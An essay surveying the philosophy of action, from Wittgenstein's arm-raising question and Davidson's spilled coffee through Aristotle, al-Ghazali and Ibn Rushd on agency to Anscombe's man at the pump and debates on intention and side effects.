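# One's own act and a mere event: intention, authorship, and the difference between doing something and knowing about it

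## Doing something, undergoing something and knowing about something

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something. It begins from a distinction that everyone already draws between acts (also called "actions"), such as walking to the shop, signing a letter or insulting an uncle, and things a person undergoes, such as catching a cold, slipping on the ice or growing older. Courts depend on this distinction because a shove and a stumble can cause the same injury.

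It is hard to say what the difference between doing something and undergoing something consists in. It can't just be the difference between being active and being passive, because a fire is active when it burns a log but does not act in the way that ants do when they build a nest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle also separates what animals in general can do from what human beings do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting against an injustice. There is also a puzzle about knowledge, since someone who waves to a friend does not usually have to look to know that she is waving, while the friend does.

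### Subtracting the arm

Much of the modern discussion goes back to one remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When someone raises her arm, her arm goes up. Wittgenstein asked what is left after subtracting the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

A person's arm can go up without her raising it, for instance when somebody tickles her in her sleep. On film, this might look the same as her raising it. So, on the common reading of the remark, an act must contain something that the mere movement lacks, and philosophers have to say what it is. Early modern philosophers such as Descartes and Hobbes said it was a desire or an act of will. Their successors usually say it is an intention, and most of them hold some form of the causal theory of action, on which a movement is an intentional act because certain mental states caused it in the right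 way. Robert Audi, in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, agrees that the plausible answers since the 1950s have been broadly causal, but finds "an intention caused it" too simple as it stands.

Wittgenstein considers several candidates for the remainder in the neighbouring remarks and doesn't seem happy with any of them. It is not a wish, because someone who raises her arm has not been wishing for it to go up, and she does not use a wish as a tool for lifting it. Nor is it a feeling. He imagines a man in a laboratory, eyes shut, with an electric current running through him, who says that he is moving his arm up and down while the arm stays still. The man has the feeling without the movement. Wittgenstein does affirm that someone who raises her arm does not wait for it to go up, the way she might wait for a pounding heart to settle. Scholars dispute whether he wanted his readers to find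 the remainder or to stop looking for it, but the surrounding remarks read more like a warning against looking.

Some philosophers reject the subtraction outright. Whatever is red is coloured, but nobody can subtract "coloured" from "red" and be left with a second ingredient that, added to colour, makes red. Raising an arm may be similar, in that there is no independent movement to which something inward is added. Douglas Lavin, in *On the Problem of Action* (2013), calls the opposing view "decompositional" because it treats an act as something inward plus something outward, with a causal link between them. He objects that this view makes the agent's own standpoint on her act a separable factor, outside the event that is supposed to be her act. Lavin develops an alternative on which the act is itself an exercise of reason, extended over time, rather than merely something that reason sets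 off.

A defender of the subtraction can reply that the sleeper's arm and the waver's arm still trace the same path, and that something has to account for the difference. This seems fair, and anyone who refuses to name an ingredient needs to say more than that one of the movements is an act.

### The spilled coffee

Donald Davidson's *Agency* (1971) describes a morning on which somebody's violin practice wakes him. He dozes, gets up, washes, shaves, dresses, turns off a light in the hall, pours himself coffee, stumbles on the edge of the dining-room rug, and spills the coffee while fumbling for the *New York Times*. Getting up and shaving are things he did, while being woken and stumbling are things that happened to him. Dozing is perhaps a borderline case. Grammatical form does not show which is which, since "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, but only the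 first reports an act.

The verb "spill" leaves the question open too. Davidson considers three cases, and in each it is correct to say that he spilled the coffee. He may spill the coffee on purpose. He may mean to spill what is in his cup, believing it is tea when it is coffee. Or someone may jiggle his hand, making him spill it.

When someone jiggles his hand, the man is not the agent of anything. In the tea case, he did not spill the coffee on purpose, since he did not know there was coffee in the cup, but the spill did not merely happen to him, as the stumble did. On Davidson's account, the man did one thing, which can be described in more than one way. His act was intentional under the description "spilling the contents of the cup" but not under the description "spilling the coffee". Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras (a wall hanging), but he does not intentionally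 kill Polonius, even though that man is Polonius and there is only one killing.

Davidson concludes from this that a person is the agent of an event if and only if some description of what he did makes it true to say that he did it intentionally. It follows that there is no fixed class of intentional acts, because Hamlet's thrust would have to be both inside the class and outside it. But whether an event was somebody's act at all does not depend on how anyone describes it.

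The criterion also explains how a mistake can be an act. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, though one can pretend to. But whoever misreads a sign is intentionally reading it, so the misreading is an act. Tripping over the rug, by contrast, is something the man underwent. Davidson still allows that he tripped himself, unintentionally, because his walk to the dining room was intentional and caused him to trip.

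Davidson was not satisfied with his criterion because it picks out acts by means of intention, which he thought a more obscure notion than agency. He spent much of the rest of the essay looking for a mark of agency that does not rely on intention, but he did not find one.

### The accordion

Along the way he found a peculiarity in how people talk about acts. A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler outside. It is then true that the man moved his finger, flicked the switch, turned on the light and alerted the prowler, even if he did not know anyone was there. Each effect supplies a new description of what he did. Joel Feinberg named this the "accordion effect" in a 1965 essay. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, retells Feinberg's example in which Peter opens a door, the noise or sight of it startles Paul, and Paul dies of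 a heart attack. One can say both that Peter opened a door and that he killed Paul.

A person is the agent of an effect only if it results from something they did. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call for a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but nobody would count him as the agent. A person also may not be the agent when the effect comes about through someone else's act. Fockner notes that causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Similarly, if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, it does not follow that Jones shot Clifford. Whether Jones killed him is less clear, and Davidson left it open.

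It is tempting to say that the act itself stretches to take in its effects. Davidson thinks this confuses the act with its description. His example is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once her hand has moved in the required way, there is nothing further for her to do; what remains is the poison's business. So her killing the king just is her moving her hand, under a description that mentions the outcome. He generalises: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." (In 1979 he added a note that the sentence misleads out of context.)

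If the queen's hand movement and her killing of the king are one act, then she had already killed him while he was still alive, which sounds wrong. Alvin Goldman and other critics took such oddities as evidence that these are two acts. But on their alternative, there are too many acts. If every difference in description makes for a different act, then someone who pours at midnight, smiling, has performed a pouring, a pouring at midnight and a smiling pouring. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out replies on both sides, all of which have drawbacks.

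A more radical doubt concerns the hand movement, which the queen supposedly makes without doing anything else first. In Michael Thompson's example, someone who pushes a stone from one place to another also intentionally pushes it halfway, and half of that distance, and so on without end, so there is no smallest act. One may wonder whether anybody pushes a stone its first hair's breadth on purpose. But Lavin, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, starts from the opposite assumption. If there were a smallest act, it would still take time, and so would consist of events that the agent was not herself doing, even though they made up her own act. This is the same objection that was made to the subtraction, now applied to the hand movement.

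### Doing, causing, knowing

Three contrasts are at work in these examples, and they do not line up with one another.

Spilling something deliberately is doing, and having one's hand jiggled is undergoing, but the verb "do" is a poor guide to the cases in between. People cough, blink, blush and thrash about in seizures, and in a thin sense they "do" all of these things. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* adds Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider, which directs the movements of its own legs as it crosses a table and so acts in a weak sense, presumably without any view about why. The same entry describes a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a certain path. The movement of her right arm is her act, but the movement of her left arm is an event in her body that she causes, wants and steers without performing it.

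Doing something on purpose also differs from merely causing it. The man at the switch turned on the light on purpose and alerted the prowler by accident. The distinction is harder to draw when the agent foresees an effect. If the man had known the prowler was there and not cared, alerting the prowler would have been a side effect, a result that an agent foresees but seeks neither for its own sake nor as a means. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed to draw the distinction by asking where a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies.

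The last contrast is between knowing by doing and knowing by finding out. Wittgenstein imagines someone who announces that he is about to take two powders and that half an hour later he will be sick. Both statements are predictions about the speaker. He presumably expects to be sick because of what he has learned about the powders, but his statement that he will take them is not based on observing his own behaviour. Wittgenstein suggests that voluntary movement is marked by the absence of surprise. A man who has decided to ring a bell at five does not report, when the clock strikes, that he sees his arm going up.

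Anscombe calls an agent's knowledge of what he is intentionally doing practical knowledge. Philosophers dispute how special it is. Wittgenstein discussed a speaker who predicts that he will take some powders and then be sick. He denied that it explains anything to call the speaker an agent with regard to the powders and an observer with regard to the sickness, and he thought it irrelevant whether the first sort of prediction is any more infallible than the second. It is also hard to believe that sensations from the muscles and joints play no part in how people know what their limbs are doing.

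Still, the contrast is clear in the coffee example. The man who believes he has tea knows without looking that he is emptying his cup. He finds out that he is spilling *coffee* from the colour of the stain, like anybody else in the room. Davidson accepted a modest principle of this kind. An agent must know what he is doing under some description, but many true descriptions of his act may be news to him.

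### Four questions about one spill

We can ask whether a person caused something, did it, did it on purpose, or is responsible for it. In conversation, people who answer yes to one of these questions easily go on to answer yes to the next.

The coffee example shows the difference between causing something, doing it and doing it on purpose. The man who wanted to spill coffee caused the spill, did it, and did it on purpose. The man who thought he had tea also caused the spill and did it, but he did not spill coffee on purpose. When someone else jiggles the man's hand, the hand's movement is among the causes of the spill, so the man caused it in a weak sense, but he did not do anything.

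Responsibility does not follow simply from any of these answers, partly because the word has more than one meaning. When people say that a low-pressure system is responsible for bad weather, they mean only that it caused it, and Feinberg's account of the accordion effect relied on this usage. In law and morals the word means more than that, and it sometimes applies where there is no act. Jennifer Hornsby's *Action* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the case of Jane, who intentionally does not answer a question. Others may blame her for it, though her not answering was not an event. Under negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of fault), a person can be held responsible for an effect even when nothing she did or left undone was intentional. Foresight may also matter, since a judge may want to know whether the defendant foresaw the damage even if she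 never aimed at it.

Conversely, someone can do something deliberately and deserve no blame. J. L. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, separates two similar-sounding defences, justification and excuse, with the example of a dropped tea-tray. One person says that an emotional storm was about to break out. This is a justification, because the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that dropping the tray was bad. Another says that there was a wasp, which is an excuse, because the speaker admits that dropping the tray was bad but does not accept full responsibility.

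John Hyman argues in *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015) that human agency has physical, psychological, intellectual and ethical dimensions, none of which reduces to another. He blames much of the confusion on the old idea of a "will", which conflated these dimensions. His division supports asking the four questions one at a time, though it differs slightly from them because he gives knowledge its own dimension.

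Most philosophers use intention to decide whether something was an act, and only then consider responsibility. *Social Anatomy of Action*, a 1997 Pittsburgh dissertation, reverses this order. It derives the difference between raising an arm and an arm's rising from the kind of responsibility a person has for a task. If that is right, we would need to know what others could properly expect of the coffee drinker before we could decide whether he did anything.

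## The man carried off by the wind and the man thrown into the fire: when a cause is an agent

Aristotle also approaches acts through responsibility. At the start of Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people praise and blame one another for what they do voluntarily, but pardon and sometimes pity those who act involuntarily. Anyone who studies virtue therefore needs to tell the two kinds of act apart, and so does a legislator who sets rewards and punishments.

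Aristotle counts an act as involuntary if it comes about through compulsion or ignorance. An act is compelled only if whatever starts the movement lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it. His examples are a man carried off by the wind and a man carried off by captors. The captors are agents and the wind is not, but in both cases the man himself has done nothing.

### The captain in the storm

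A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm is harder to classify. Nobody throws goods into the sea for its own sake, but any sensible person will do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle compares this case with one in which a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and threatens to kill them unless the man does something shameful. Both men might say afterwards that they had no choice.

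Aristotle calls acts like the captain's "mixed" but thinks they are closer to the voluntary. We have to judge an act as of the moment when the agent does it, and at that moment, in the storm, the captain prefers to lose the cargo. The movement of his arms also starts in him, and when a movement starts in a man, it is up to him whether to make it. The act is involuntary only "in the abstract", because nobody would choose it for itself.

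The wind carries a man off whatever he thinks about it. The storm is also external, but the captain throws his cargo into the sea only because he cares more about his crew than about his goods. A greedier captain in the same storm might have kept everything on board.

The captain does not necessarily deserve blame. Aristotle thinks people sometimes even deserve praise for such acts, if they put up with something shameful or painful for the sake of something fine. He allows pardon where the pressure is more than human nature can bear, though he thinks some things are so bad that a person should die rather than do them. In a play by Euripides, Alcmaeon claims that he was forced to kill his mother, and Aristotle finds his reasons absurd. Aristotle also denies that pleasant things compel us from outside. If they did, everything anybody did would be compulsory, since people do everything for the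 sake of what is pleasant or noble.

For Aristotle, ignorance excuses only if it concerns the particulars of the act, such as what the person is doing, to whom, with what instrument and how hard. Someone may fire a catapult by accident when he only wants to show how it works, or kill a man with a drink meant to save his life. Not knowing that it is wrong to poison people is no excuse, because people blame a man for that kind of ignorance. Drunkenness is no excuse either, since Aristotle attributes a drunk man's act to the drink rather than to ignorance. Later in Book III he mentions laws that double the penalty for drunken offenders, who could have stayed sober.

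If the person feels no regret on learning what he did, Aristotle calls the act "not voluntary" rather than "involuntary". The classification of an act therefore depends partly on a feeling that comes after it.

For Aristotle, an act is voluntary if its origin is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. This distinction differs from the one between what a person does and what happens to him. Aristotle counts both the man in the wind and the man with the catapult as involuntary cases, which makes sense if the question is whom to pardon. But the man in the wind did nothing, whereas letting off the catapult was the other man's act on Davidson's criterion, because he was intentionally showing how it worked.

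The requirement that the origin be "in the agent" means that it must be up to him whether the thing happens. An origin inside his body isn't enough, since Aristotle says in Book V that growing old and dying, which happen through processes inside us and which we know about, are neither voluntary nor involuntary. But the agent does not have to deliberate, since Aristotle thinks that children and animals act voluntarily too.

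### Whether fire does anything

The Sunni theologian al-Ghazali, in *Tahafut al-Falasifa* (The Incoherence of the Philosophers, about 1095), asked for more than this. The book attacks twenty doctrines of Arabic-language philosophers in Aristotle's tradition, chiefly al-Farabi and Ibn Sina (Avicenna). In its third discussion, he accuses them of dishonesty for calling God the maker of the world. By his account, they believed that the world follows from God by necessity, as light follows from the sun. Al-Ghazali replies that whatever follows in this way is not an act. He defines an agent as one who acts through will and free choice and knows what he wills. A lamp causes light and a man causes his shadow, but anyone who says that the lamp "makes" the light is stretching the word, based only on the similarity that agents are causes too.

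Al-Ghazali then presents his opponents' reply that "act" is a general term covering both natural and voluntary acts, just as it covers acts with and without an instrument. If will were part of the meaning of "act", they argue, "natural act" would be a contradiction and "voluntary act" a repetition, and neither phrase strikes people that way. Al-Ghazali accepts both consequences. He thinks "natural act" is a contradiction, but people are too used to the metaphor to notice. "He acted voluntarily" is repetitive but harmless, like "he saw it with his eye", which a speaker might say because people also talk of seeing with the heart.

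The opponents next appeal to ordinary Arabic. Arabs say that fire burns, a sword cuts, snow cools and bread satisfies hunger, and to the opponents it seems arbitrary to call all of this metaphor. Al-Ghazali responds by considering an event that depends on two things, one voluntary and the other not, and asking which of them people attribute it to. If a man throws another into a fire and the victim dies, people call the man the killer, not the fire, even though the fire was the nearer cause of death and the man only brought the fire and the victim together. Al-Ghazali asks why people would attribute the killing to the man alone, on the basis of reason, usage and language alike, if "agent" applied to both in the same sense.

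Sabih Ahmad Kamali's 1963 translation uses "murderer" and "responsibility for the murder", while Simon van den Bergh's uses "killer". "Killer" is the safer choice because the Arabic word, *qatil*, simply means one who kills. With "murderer", the example would prove nothing, because everybody agrees that a fire cannot commit murder.

The Andalusian philosopher Ibn Rushd, known in Latin as Averroes, answered al-Ghazali passage by passage in the following century in *Tahafut al-Tahafut* (The Incoherence of the Incoherence). He defines an agent as whatever brings something from potentiality to actuality. Something warm and dry is potentially fire, and a fire that turns it into fire is an agent in the full sense. Al-Ghazali had compared the phrase "natural act" to talk of willing without knowing what one wills. Ibn Rushd agrees that such willing is impossible, because knowledge is part of the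 definition of will. But he says knowledge is not part of the definition of acting, since one thing can actualise another without knowing it.

Ibn Rushd does not count every cause as an agent. He agrees with al-Ghazali that a man is the agent of his shadow only in a manner of speaking, but he gives a different reason, which is that the shadow cannot be separated from the man as a product can be from its agent.

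He has a short reply to the fire case. Nobody attributes an act to its instrument, but only to whoever first set things moving, so the man who throws another into a fire is the agent and the fire is his instrument. But suppose a fire burns someone without anybody's having chosen it. Then, according to Ibn Rushd, "nobody would say that the fire burned him metaphorically". He accuses al-Ghazali of a familiar fallacy, which is to infer that something holds without qualification because it holds in a certain respect. Fire is not the agent when somebody uses it to kill, and al-Ghazali concludes that it is never an agent at all. (Ibn Rushd is relying on what people would say, although he has just dismissed the appeal to Arabic usage as "dialectical and of no importance".)

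### The killer and the burnt letter

"Instrument" is not a perfect word for the fire, because a man wields a sword but does not wield a fire he throws somebody into, and al-Ghazali had stressed how little the thrower does. Still, Ibn Rushd's variation is hard to answer. Suppose Aristotle's wind carries a man into a fire. No will is involved, unless it is God's, so on al-Ghazali's definition we could say only metaphorically that the fire killed the man, or even that it burned him.

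Al-Ghazali's example probably shows more than whom we blame. A man who throws an old letter into the fire has burned it, even if nobody has reason to blame him. So people trace a result back to the person who willed it even when blame is not at issue, which supports al-Ghazali's view. But the fire also burned the letter, and nobody feels that the two statements compete. In al-Ghazali's example, saying that the man killed and saying that the fire killed seem to compete because "the killer" suggests one particular person who has to answer for a death.

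The example therefore supports a weaker claim than he wanted. A willing agent can be the one who did something even though something else caused it more directly, as the man at the switch alerted the prowler by means of the light. It does not follow that the more direct cause acted only metaphorically.

Al-Ghazali's own theology makes the example even stranger. A little later he discusses a man who moves his finger in a bowl of water. He says that the finger has no act because the agent is the man who wills the movement, which fits the fire case. But he then denies that the man moves the water, and attributes its motion directly to God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali*, he also holds that God makes cotton burn when fire touches it, with or without intermediaries such as angels. If the water's motion is not the act of the man who stirs it, it is hard to see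 how the victim's death can be the act of the man who throws him. Al-Ghazali could reply that he was using his opponents' way of talking against them, and he does say in his preface that he means to attack the philosophers, not to defend a position of his own.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about a word. Ibn Rushd grants that if "agent" means someone who performs a willed act, then calling fire an agent is a metaphor. He also draws the distinction al-Ghazali cares about, but within the class of agents. Natural agents always do the same thing, as hot things always heat, while voluntary agents act from knowledge and deliberation, doing a thing at one time and its opposite at another. Ibn Rushd's version seems better because it lets us say that fire lacks knowledge and deliberation without denying that it burns things.

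Ibn Rushd puts God in neither class. He thinks that God acts from knowledge but doesn't will as people do, since someone who wills a thing lacks it, and God lacks nothing.

### Acts that God creates

Muslim theologians had by then been arguing for centuries about whether human beings can do one thing or its opposite. Thiele (2016), in *Conceptions of Self-Determination in Fourth/Tenth-Century Muslim Theology*, reconstructs the two main positions. The Muʿtazilites, an early school of rational theology, argued that if God justly rewards and punishes people for their acts, he cannot have created those acts. People must originate them and must have had the power to do otherwise.

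The Basra branch of the school, the leading one in the tenth century, appealed to the common experience that we act as we intend. Someone who means to stand up usually does, and if she means to stay in her chair, she stays there. It would be a remarkable coincidence if her movements kept matching her intentions but were not her own acts.

This is good evidence, but not conclusive. Soldiers usually march when their general intends them to, but their marching is not his act. An opponent can also say that God creates both the intention and the movement that matches it, in which case there is no coincidence to explain.

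The Basrans did not think that intentions or motives make acts happen. They argued that an agent would not be autonomous if his act depended causally on anything besides his own power. (Modern defenders of agent causation, the view that agents cause their acts directly, say something similar.) For the Basrans, motives explain why one act is more likely than another, and some are so strong that an agent can hardly resist them, but even these do not make an act inevitable. They concluded that a sleeper or an unconscious man also determines what he does, although he has no motives. So they cited the match between our acts and our intentions as evidence that the acts are ours, but did not think this match makes them ours.

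Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044), who had studied with the Basrans' leading theologian, found this hard to accept. If a person has equal power to do a thing or its opposite, something must explain why he does one and not the other. Abu al-Husayn said it was his motive, or the stronger of his motives if they conflict. He thought sleepers have motives too, which make sense within their dreams and which they may forget on waking. He did not think that explaining acts by motives threatened freedom, because a person without a motive keeps his power to act, just as a tailor who cannot sew for lack of a needle still has the ability to sew.

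Abu al-Hasan al-Ashʿari (d. 935) left the Muʿtazilites and founded the rival school to which al-Ghazali later belonged. He argued that an omnipotent God must create everything that happens, including human acts, because God would be weak if anything happened that he had not created. Al-Ashʿari also held that people can do only what they actually do. He wrote, "If the unbeliever were capable of believing, he would believe."

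Al-Ashʿari still needed to explain how people can be responsible for what they do, and he began with the difference between trembling and walking. God creates both movements, but only the person who trembles feels that he cannot help it. Al-Ashʿari held that weakness accompanies trembling, while walking is accompanied by a power that God creates in the person at that moment. The person who walks "acquires" the act. The term, *kasb*, comes from the Qurʾan, where it often refers to the deeds for which people must answer.

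On Thiele's reading, al-Ashʿari bases responsibility on willingness instead of on the ability to do otherwise. Thiele compares John Locke's example of a man who happily stays in a room, unaware that the door has been locked. He could not leave, but he stays because he wants to. The comparison is limited because the locked door does not produce the man's staying, whereas al-Ashʿari's God produces the walk, and the walker's power merely accompanies it. It is hard to see how people can be responsible for acts they do not cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same objection to occasionalism, the school's general view that God creates every event directly and created things do not cause one another.

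Ibn Rushd objects that al-Ghazali's school, which denies human beings any influence on reality, can hardly insist that voluntary acts are the only real ones. Its opponents could just as well say that fire acts literally and people act only metaphorically.

Abu Bakr al-Baqillani (d. 1013), a later Ashʿarite, tried to give the person's power more to do. He no longer made acquisition depend on the will, probably in part because he regarded willing as itself an acquired act. If each acquired act required an earlier act of will, there would be no end to them. He suggested instead that a person's power relates to his act as knowledge relates to what is known. The relation is real, and it concerns this object and no other, but it does not bring the object into existence. This puts the agent no nearer to his act than an observer is to a fact. (Thomas Aquinas would later distinguish knowledge of that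 kind from knowledge that causes what it knows.)

Perhaps for this reason al-Baqillani gives another answer when he discusses praise and blame. God creates the act, but the person's power gives it a certain attribute, and commands, praise and punishment apply to that attribute. Al-Shahrastani, a twelfth-century theologian, explained that God creates a movement and the person determines whether it is a case of standing up, sitting down or praying. On that explanation, the theory would be close to Davidson's point that the same movement can be intentional under one description and not under another, except that here the person settles which descriptions are true. Thiele thinks that al-Shahrastani was adapting the theory to his own views. Al-Baqillani apparently held that human power works sometimes in one way and sometimes in the other, but Thiele finds nothing in the surviving volumes about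 what determines which.

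## The man at the pump: which effects an agent brings about on purpose

If one movement can have many true descriptions, as Davidson thought, we need a way to tell which of them describe something the agent did on purpose. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) uses the example of a man at a pump to develop an answer.

The man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Somebody else has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are the party chiefs of a great state and their families. They are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that if they die, good men will take power and govern well. He has told the man at the pump all of this, and the man goes on pumping.

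*Anscombe's Intention*, an essay for students from God and the Good Life, reprints Anscombe's description of a man working a pump. His arm goes up and down, its muscles contract, and substances form in his nerve fibres. The arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one place the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe ends the passage by asking what the man is doing. He is replenishing a water supply, making a face appear on a rockery, tapping out a rhythm and poisoning a household, all by moving one arm.

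### The question "Why?"

Anscombe says that an act is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, separates this sense from two others. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries and a friend asks why, the friend may want evidence, such as a sign that said so. If the lights go out and someone asks why, she wants a cause, such as a blown fuse. In Anscombe's sense, the question is about a person's reason for acting. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture and someone asks why, the answer may be that he needed more coffee.

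Anscombe wants to identify the sense of "Why?" that asks for a reason for acting. Defining it that way would be circular, because "reason for acting" is no clearer than "intentional", so she instead looks at how people reject the question.

One way to reject the question "Why are you doing that?" is to say, "I was not aware I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, so he can give this reply if we ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank. His reply doesn't prove anything, since he may be lying. And if he said he didn't know he was sawing a plank at all, we would wonder what he meant.

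Someone can also reject the question by saying that he knew what he was doing only because he noticed it. The man at the pump might say this about the clicking, of which he has no practical knowledge.

Anscombe's most awkward case is a man who knocks a cup off a table. Asked why, he says that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He can explain what he did without investigating, but his explanation gives a cause. Coming before the act is not enough to make it a cause, because a reason can also refer to the past, as when a man asked why he killed someone replies, "He killed my father." She explains the difference by saying that revenge involves ideas of good and harm, while being startled does not.

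According to Speaks's summary, a person accepts the question if he mentions something in the past that he regards as good or bad, interprets his act, or mentions something in the future. He also accepts it if he says "No particular reason." Anscombe argues that people could not all give this answer all the time, because then neither the question nor intentional action would exist.

Speaks thinks the test fails as a definition. A man who deceives himself about his motives doesn't know why he is acting, but he may still be acting intentionally. Someone who falls over from dizziness may know without looking that he is falling and that dizziness is making him fall, but he does not fall on purpose. Anscombe has some reply to both cases. She allows "I don't know why I did it" as an answer that accepts the question, and she could say that the dizziness, like the face at the window, is only a cause.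 But then the test depends mostly on the difference between causes and reasons, which she had hoped to explain.

Not knowing what you are doing matters more for some kinds of act than for others. Bierson and Schwenkler, in *What Is the Bearing of Thinking on Doing?*, bring together what Anscombe wrote about this over the following decade. The man who mistook his coffee for tea and spilled it still spilled coffee. But someone who thought that a wedding was only a rehearsal has not married anybody. To commit murder, a killer must know that he is killing someone, but he need not think of it as murder. A soldier who believes that nothing done in war is murder may therefore still commit it.

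Ignorance does not always excuse a person, either. Bierson and Schwenkler imagine a counsellor at a summer camp who skips a dull meeting about allergies and then kills a child with a peanut butter sandwich. She did not know the sandwich was dangerous, but it was her job to know. Anscombe would call this ignorance voluntary. So if a man at a pump covers his ears when somebody starts to tell him about the water, he can truthfully say that he did not know, but we can still hold him responsible for the deaths.

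### From the arm to the household

The question "Why?" can be asked again about each answer. The man is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is already doing, and Anscombe concludes that he is performing one act, which is intentional under each of these descriptions. The shadow and the clicking are not among the answers, because he does nothing for their sake.

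The descriptions run from means to end. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) points out that someone planning the act would go through them in reverse. He would start with the deaths he wanted and work back to something he could do with his arm. Aristotle had described practical reasoning this way, and McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe’s Intention*, quotes Anscombe's admission that she did not realise the order was the same until she had reached her results.

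The answers can go beyond anything the man is now doing. He may say that he is poisoning the household so that everyone will have a good life under better rulers. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, counts getting rid of the government as part of the act but utopia as something the man hopes for, because he has no working idea of how the one would lead to the other. There are also limits on what he can sensibly answer. A person who says he is going upstairs to fetch his camera, when he knows the camera is in the basement, has not told us why he is going upstairs.

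Anscombe uses this order to argue against the idea that an intention is something extra that accompanies a movement and makes it intentional. Millgram explains her argument with a man who is making a salad on a soapy chopping board. He means to chop vegetables but not to put soap in the salad. If his intention were separate from the movement, it would have to pick out the first description and leave out the second. But something merely attached to the movement could pick out any description, even one on which the chopping is part of his commute. On this view, the man at the pump could also clear himself of murder by deciding that his intention was only to get paid.

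Millgram doesn't find this convincing on its own, and he seems to be right. Most philosophers who believe intentions are mental states think an intention directs the movement as it happens. A state that directs the chopping of vegetables has to fit what is happening on the board, so it can't be an intention to commute. Still, the man who says he is only there for the money is a problem for everybody.

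### The pumper who only wants his pay

Suppose the man hears about the poison and believes it, but has no interest in politics. When someone asks why he is poisoning the household, he says he doesn't care about that and is just doing his job. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, calls him Indifferent Gardener, and calls the man who wants the party chiefs dead Murderous Gardener. They make the same movements with the same results, and both know what will happen to the people in the house.

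Anscombe says that the indifferent man's answer is not the kind that marks an act as intentional. He pumps and fills the cistern intentionally, but the poisoning is a side effect. She still holds him responsible for it. Bierson and Schwenkler note that she classes the known results of an intentional act as voluntary, and in her later writings "voluntary" covers whatever we can hold a person responsible for.

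Paul doubts that Anscombe's followers can make this distinction. On their view, what a person does intentionally depends on his practical knowledge, and each gardener knows equally well that he is poisoning people. The question "Why?" doesn't clearly distinguish them either. The indifferent man could truthfully reply that he is poisoning the household to earn his pay, because he has to fill the cistern and this is the only water there is. That sounds like a reason. Paul concludes that the difference must lie in some attitude other than knowledge. She calls this attitude a commitment, and it represents a result as something to bring about.

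van Miltenburg (2012), in *Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects*, replies that the knowledge of the poison does not play the same part in the two men's acts. If the indifferent man had never heard about the poison, he would have pumped just the same. The murderous man would not have bothered. And if they both learned that the water was clean after all, the murderous man would look for another way to kill the party chiefs, while the indifferent man would carry on and collect his wages. Van Miltenburg also complains that it explains very little to say that people are committed to some results because they have mental states called commitments.

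His test separates the two men and shows what is odd about the answer Paul supplies. If there were a second pump beside the first, connected to a clean well and just as easy to work, only the murderous man would have a reason to stay where he is. The indifferent man's reason for filling the cistern is therefore to earn his pay, but that is not really a reason he has for poisoning anybody. He just doesn't think the poison matters enough to stop him. It is less clear whether this vindicates Anscombe's followers, because Paul can use the same test to detect her commitments, as van Miltenburg concedes in a footnote.

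The test also gives some protection against a man who lies about his intentions or fools himself about them. Millgram quotes Anscombe's scorn for people who think they can bribe a politician innocently by telling themselves they are only giving a friend a gift. The money was a bribe if it would have stopped as soon as the politician stopped voting the way they wanted.

### Intentional but not intended

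Many philosophers disagree with Anscombe about the indifferent man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), which cites Gilbert Harman and Michael Bratman, he poisons the household intentionally even though he does not intend to.

If Harman and Bratman are right about the man at the pump, then what Bratman named the Simple View is false. That view says that a person does something intentionally only if he intends to do it. The encyclopedia suggests a weaker principle instead, that whatever we do intentionally is either something we intended or a foreseen or desired result of something we intended. The man's case fits this principle because he intended to pump the water. The entry adds that this is only a necessary condition, because we don't intentionally bring about every foreseen result of an intended act.

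A defender of the Simple View can side with Anscombe and deny that the man poisons anyone intentionally. Bratman has another argument that does not depend on side effects. He imagines an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He knows this, but he goes for both because it gives him a better chance of hitting one. Through skill, he hits the target on the left.

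He surely hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying for the target on the right in the same way, so he must have intended to hit that one too. That would mean he intended to do two things he knew he could not do together, which is irrational. Yet the way he plays is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player did not intend to hit either target. He intended to try for each of them, and what Bratman calls a guiding desire controlled his hands.

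Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's account has too many states that look like intentions. The player aims at the target, picks means to hit it and corrects his hand when it drifts. If he does not thereby intend to hit it, we need to know what intending adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways of keeping the Simple View. On the first, the player intends to hit each target, and we may sometimes have good reason to hold intentions that cannot all succeed. On the second, he partly intends to hit each target, much as a person may partly believe something.

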